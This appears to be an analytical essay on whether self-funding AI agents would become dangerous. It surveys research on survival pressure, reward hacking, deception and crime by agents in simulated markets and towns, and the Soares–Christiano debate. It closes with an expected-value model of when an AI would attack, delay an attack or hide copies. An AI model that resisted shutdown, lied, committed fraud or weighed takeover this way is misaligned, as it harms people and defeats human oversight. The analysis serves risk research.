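A system can also be very capable and accept being switched off. Imagine a model that could break into a power company's network but stops at once when its operator interrupts an authorised test. It is able to do harm but has no reason to. In the simulated town, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Emergence AI reports that Mira's diary described the vote as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A language model can write such a line as role-play, but the case shows that an agent told to survive won't always try to.

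Some of the people most worried about AI also separate ability from motive. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that advanced AI systems could overpower humanity if something pointed them towards that goal, which is a separate claim from saying that something would.

But people who worry about this risk only need to show that an AI that can survive on its own is much more likely than other software to be dangerous, which could be true without entailment. Boat owners, for example, probably swim better than most people, even though owning a boat doesn't entail being able to swim.

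### Skills that serve both purposes

An AI that supports itself has to find customers, handle money, copy itself and avoid removal. It could use most of the same skills to do damage.

| Skill | Use in surviving | Use in doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | Getting onto machines without paying | Disabling a hospital or a power company |
| Persuading strangers | Winning customers and hosts | Fraud, blackmail, recruiting helpers |
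| Passing as a person | Opening accounts | Running one scam under many names |
| Copying itself and hiding | Outlasting takedowns | Keeping an attack going after defenders notice |
| Holding and moving money | Paying for servers | Hiring people and buying materials |

An AI with willing hosts and satisfied customers needs fewer of these skills, because it doesn't have to break in anywhere or pretend to be human. Some of the most dangerous abilities, such as making a pathogen, are also missing from the table, and an agent could sell customs advice for years without them.

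The model it runs on may have the knowledge to do harm anyway. Developers train general models, and one that can finish freelance projects in animation, data analysis and report writing has probably also learned a good deal of biology and chemistry. This seems to me the best reason to expect a model that can earn money to be able to do harm too. But the same model would have that knowledge on its developer's own servers, so the survival drive isn't what makes it dangerous. Independence gives it time and money, and leaves nobody able to stop it.

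If 1,000 copies each make a profit of $6 a day, together they make about $2.2 million a year, enough to hire a lot of people. But a population that spends all its profit on new copies has nothing left for anything else, and one that saves up for an attack grows more slowly.

A larger population also makes it more likely that some copies are dangerous, even if the typical copy isn't. In a rogue-replication version of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, about 100,000 AI systems run without human oversight by November 2026. Of these, 70% seek income, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Those percentages are invented, and nothing on that scale had come to light by December. But 3% of 100,000 is 3,000 destructive systems, which could do serious harm even if most of the others earned money legitimately.

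Training may also link survival and harm. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's research on whether AI systems could start unauthorised operations inside AI companies. It suggests that AI systems might grab computing power because of how they are trained, rather than out of hostility. Developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have. On METR's hardest tasks, agents routinely tried to cheat. An agent trained this way might be good at making money but careless about whom it hurts.

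Some evidence suggests that AI agents are more likely to misbehave when they are threatened with replacement. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a financial agent that manages a company's data files and annual reports, and that will be replaced if the company keeps losing money. The agent does its work perfectly under normal conditions but "plays dirty under survival pressure". The researchers then built a benchmark of 1,000 cases with other jobs and threats, and concluded that leading models may behave in risky ways when their survival is at stake.

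Other agents have put cooperation first. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents searched a simulated landscape for energy. Some models put their own survival ahead of cooperation when threatened with death, but in many trials the agents kept searching together until the energy ran out and they all died.

### The argument from dependence

The most appealing reason to think that a self-interested AI would leave humanity alone is that it needs people to supply its hardware and electricity. Until it had robots that could mine metals, drive lorries, run power stations and make chips, killing everyone would also shut the AI down. An AI that sells its services has a further reason to keep people alive, because they are its customers.

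The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts argues that both humanity and the AI would lose in that case. Power stations have countless parts that break, and people make the replacements. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge isn't written down, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship.

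A clever enough AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice an AI manufacturing chips or running its own electricity grid much more easily than one lying about its intentions. The AI could instead persuade or force the right engineers to work for it, but it would need all of them, in many countries. An AI without long-term goals might not care about dooming itself, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

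One reply is that the AI could attack before it has its own chip factory, as long as it is confident that it can build one before the existing chips wear out. It would take over everybody else's chips. Suppose a million GPUs survive, the AI needs 10,000 to run, and a sixth of those still working fail each year. It would have enough for about 25 years without making any more. Power stations could also go longer without fresh fuel if nearly everything except the data centres stopped using electricity.

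This weakens the argument about chips more than the argument about upkeep. Within days, something has to start replacing failed cards, repairing cooling pumps and clearing fallen trees from power lines. An AI with a few thousand capable robots and a large stock of spare parts might manage, but one with no robots would stop at the first fault it couldn't fix through software. A commenter under the AI Impacts post accepts that an AI would need people for some time, but fairly complains that the post contains no serious attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how long an AI would need people.

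The argument also applies to fewer people than it seems to. An AI that needs engineers and power-station crews has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to keep them free. It has no such reason to protect anyone whose work it doesn't need.

### Bees, horses and the price of sparing people

Even an AI that could manage without people might have no reason to kill them. A parable about bees is one argument for this. In 10,000 BC, a few clever bees notice how powerful humans are becoming and urge the hive to prepare for extermination. They overlook that humans need bees for pollination, and humans end up protecting bees even though they could wipe them out if they tried. The parable is part of a wider argument that powerful creatures with different aims mostly cooperate, avoid each other or pay no attention. People avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton, for example. Greater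 power makes it easier to go around a rival as well as to destroy one.

Examples from nature are weaker evidence than they seem. People leave plankton alone partly because they don't want to build houses where plankton live. Rainforest animals are a closer comparison for a species whose land and energy somebody else wants, and many have died out though nobody hated them. Counting today's peaceful relationships also leaves out the species humans have already exterminated.

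In *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares compares humans to horses, whose population fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He points out that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. He argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to humans would trade with them only until it could build something more useful out of the same materials. It would also want the energy in the sun and in living things. People who had built one superintelligence might build another that could compete with the first, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all forever.

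Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares hadn't asked how much the AI would gain. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity has comes to about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. If the AI would lose so little by sparing people, even a very slight preference would be enough to decide whether it kept them alive or got rid of them.

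Christiano still thought a takeover was about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths. He worried most about a war between AI systems, in which a few days' head start could decide the winner and any side that held back could lose. He also worried that weak systems might need to threaten people to make them back down, or might be unable to stop people from fighting back without killing them. Soares didn't expect drawn-out wars, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also doubted that developers could make an AI care even slightly about people in a way that would last as it became more capable.

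Nobody has data on any of this. Another commenter in the same discussion first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut the figure to perhaps 20%. The two men disagree less than it first appears, because both think a superintelligence could do without human workers, so neither expects its dependence on people to protect anyone for long. They differ over how much it would care about people and how hard it would have to fight.

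### Harm without hostility

An AI that earns money to keep itself running could do a lot of damage without overpowering anyone or wanting to. It might defraud customers or take someone else's computing power, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's servers.

The drift towards crime that Qu and colleagues warn about could happen gradually, without the agent having to decide to become a criminal. Ordinary malware does what its writer designed it to do, whereas an agent that keeps any change that raises its income can improve a scam by trial and error. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day from honest work and costs $24 a day to run. Each week it tries a small change, such as overstating its accuracy, making a subscription harder to cancel or answering refund requests more slowly. If ten of these changes each add 5% to its income, it will earn about $49 a day, and its daily surplus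 will have grown from $6 to about $25.

An agent that has gone this far could also hire people. Qu and colleagues imagine one that sells drugs online and pays people to deliver them, and compare it with the novel *Daemon*, in which a program recruits killers after its creator dies. They expect good alignment training to make such drift less likely, because a model that cares about the law will turn down some profitable options. But they don't expect the training to prevent it in every case if the model is under pressure to earn money for a long time.

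In one recent test, the models' characters mattered at least as much as the pressure they were under. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, has six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. With the agents under pressure to hit performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, which inflate revenue or profit on paper. It needed a partner for these trades, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. Refusing didn't stop Claude from making money, since it and GPT-6 Astra earned by far the most in the benchmark.

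*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) analyses a setting closer to the self-funding scenario. Several agents, usually four, run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can email each other. Their instructions tell them to operate profitably and neither permit nor forbid deception or collusion. A developer who wanted only income might well write similar instructions.

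Dishonest agents can harm people they never deal with. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a paper on agent marketplaces, cites the economist George Akerlof's work on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, which explains how. Suppose a good research report is worth $20 to a buyer and costs an honest seller $10 to write. A fake one costs almost nothing to produce and is worth nothing, and buyers can't tell them apart until they have paid. If 40% of the reports on sale are fake, a report is worth $12 on average, so buyers will pay at most that, and an honest seller can still make $2. If 60% are fake, the price drops to $8 and honest sellers leave. Software that produces fakes for pennies could quickly push a market past that point. Refunds and seller ratings slow this down, unless the agents can fake the ratings too.

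These harms are real but far from catastrophic. A million agents that each caused $20 of harm a day would cost the world $7.3 billion a year, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of world output. The harms would become an existential problem only if the agents came to dominate the economy. Companies run by AI might then outbid people for land, energy and political influence. People could lose their homes because they were priced out rather than attacked, much as enclosure pushed English villagers off common land they had farmed. This could happen without any of the agents wanting it. But they would first have to earn a large share of the world's income, and so far most of them have struggled to sell anything.

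### Crime in a simulated town

In September 2026, Live Science ran the headline *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which seemed to be direct evidence that agents under pressure to stay alive turn on others. The headline referred to the town that Akkil and colleagues built at the company Emergence AI.

Five copies of the town ran for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Only the models differed between copies, while the roles, rules and starting conditions were the same. Each agent had more than 120 tools, for everything from voting to writing a blog. Its energy fell constantly, and to recharge it needed credits, which it could steal or earn by impressing the other agents.

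| Model running the agents | Crimes recorded | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| A mixture of all four models | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The crimes are punches, thefts and arson. The totals come from Emergence AI's post, which gives 352 for the mixed town, but a breakdown in the paper by Akkil and colleagues gives 237.

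If agents had committed crimes to stay alive, the towns with more crime should have had more survivors, or at least more desperate agents. The table doesn't fit either pattern. The Gemini agents committed by far the most crimes, though none of them died, and the GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke the law while starving. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, reviewed the original logs and found that the deaths appeared to come from lost energy, not violence. Crime gave the agents who committed it nothing of value, and some agents died with unspent credits that would have bought more energy.

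The prompts explain some of the violence. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads a little like a suggestion to act that way. Anchor, a "conflict mediator", had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" through means that included "physical confrontations". But the prompts were identical in every town, and Claude's version of Anchor committed no crimes.

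Emergence AI hadn't supplied the town's software, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version and ran it with a newer Grok model. Three runs with identical rules produced between 0 and 33 crimes. In a later set of runs, under rules changed to reward crime, Anchor alone committed 827 of 917 crimes. Akkil and colleagues had repeated each of their experiments several times and found the same broad pattern. However, they published figures from only one run per town, and they warn against using those figures to rank models. They also chose cheap models rather than each company's best.

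Although the Claude town was peaceful, its agents told the most confirmed lies, nearly all of them about money. An agent would announce that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and ask several neighbours for one credit each, when the town's records showed that it had credits to spare. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, but from only a handful of episodes. These messages are better evidence of harm in the name of survival than the arson is, and they resemble the begging emails from iLands.

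Neighbours also affected how the agents behaved. Kade, a Claude agent, broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. Grok agents broke rules less often in mixed company, in 0.4% of their actions compared with 4.6% among other Grok agents. A self-funding agent that often deals with scammers might therefore behave worse than it did when tested alone.

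The study gives little support to the argument from dependence, which assumes that an AI looks after its own interests. The agents that starved with money in their accounts didn't do so, and neither did Anchor, which ignored punishment. In one set of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs, the typical gap between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. An AI that behaved like this might do something ruinous to itself and everyone else if it had the means.

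### Quiet earning compared with takeover

An AI that did weigh its interests carefully would compare what it could gain by taking over with what it already had. Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving if it goes on earning quietly. If it attacks, it must win, and then it must keep itself running without human help. If it fails at either, it is finished. Attacking is the better choice when

*q* × *r* × *G* > *s*

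where *q* is its chance of winning, *r* is its chance of managing without people afterwards, *s* is its chance of surviving peacefully, and *G* is how many times more it would value a successful takeover than a quiet life.

| Chance of winning | Chance of managing without people | How much better takeover must be than a quiet life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 times |
| 50% | 10% | 18 times |
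| 50% | 90% | 2 times |
| 99% | 99% | No better |

Today's agents belong above the first row. Between the second row and the third, robots and automated factories make the AI less dependent on people, so the prize it would need falls from 18 times to two times, even though it has no new weapons and is no more likely to win. The comparison could therefore reverse well before an AI was sure of victory, at about the point where it could repair its own power supply and computers. Building that machinery would be hard to hide, but companies may well build it themselves for commercial reasons.

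The value of a takeover depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants only to keep running this year gains nothing extra by ruling the world, so its *G* is one and a quiet life is the better choice in every row but the last. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible might value a takeover millions of times as much as a quiet life, and would attempt one even with a very low chance of success. Ambition is therefore a much stronger reason to attack than the wish to survive.

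A long horizon narrows that difference. An AI with a 90% chance of surviving each year has only a 12% chance of surviving for 20 years. If it wanted to be running in 20 years, it would do better with the attack in the third row, which has a 45% chance of success, provided that a takeover removed the danger. Hidden copies on many servers would make it safer not to attack. If they cut the yearly risk to 1%, the AI's chance of lasting 20 years rises to 82%, and not attacking is the better choice again. This is awkward for defenders, because the copies that make an AI harder to remove also give it less reason to fight. Hunting down an AI still makes sense if it could never win, but if it might win, being hunted leaves it with less to lose by attacking.

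The danger may not rise steadily with capability. A weak AI can't win a fight against humanity. An AI so powerful that people could never threaten it could spare them while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight preference would decide whether it did. Christiano worried about the kind of system between these two, strong enough to fight but not strong enough to spare people safely. It would still need engineers, so it would probably try threats before killing everyone. But if it threatened to switch off a country's electricity and people refused its demands, many could die.

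An AI might also delay an attack until it was more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack today has a 10% chance of success, and one in five years would have a 60% chance. Even with a 10% risk of shutdown each year, waiting gives the AI a 35% chance overall. If a rival AI raised the yearly risk of being destroyed or overtaken to 50%, waiting would give it only about a 2% chance, and it would do better to attack at once. Without such a rival, it would spend the five years doing ordinary paid work and paying its server bills, just as an AI with no plans to attack would.
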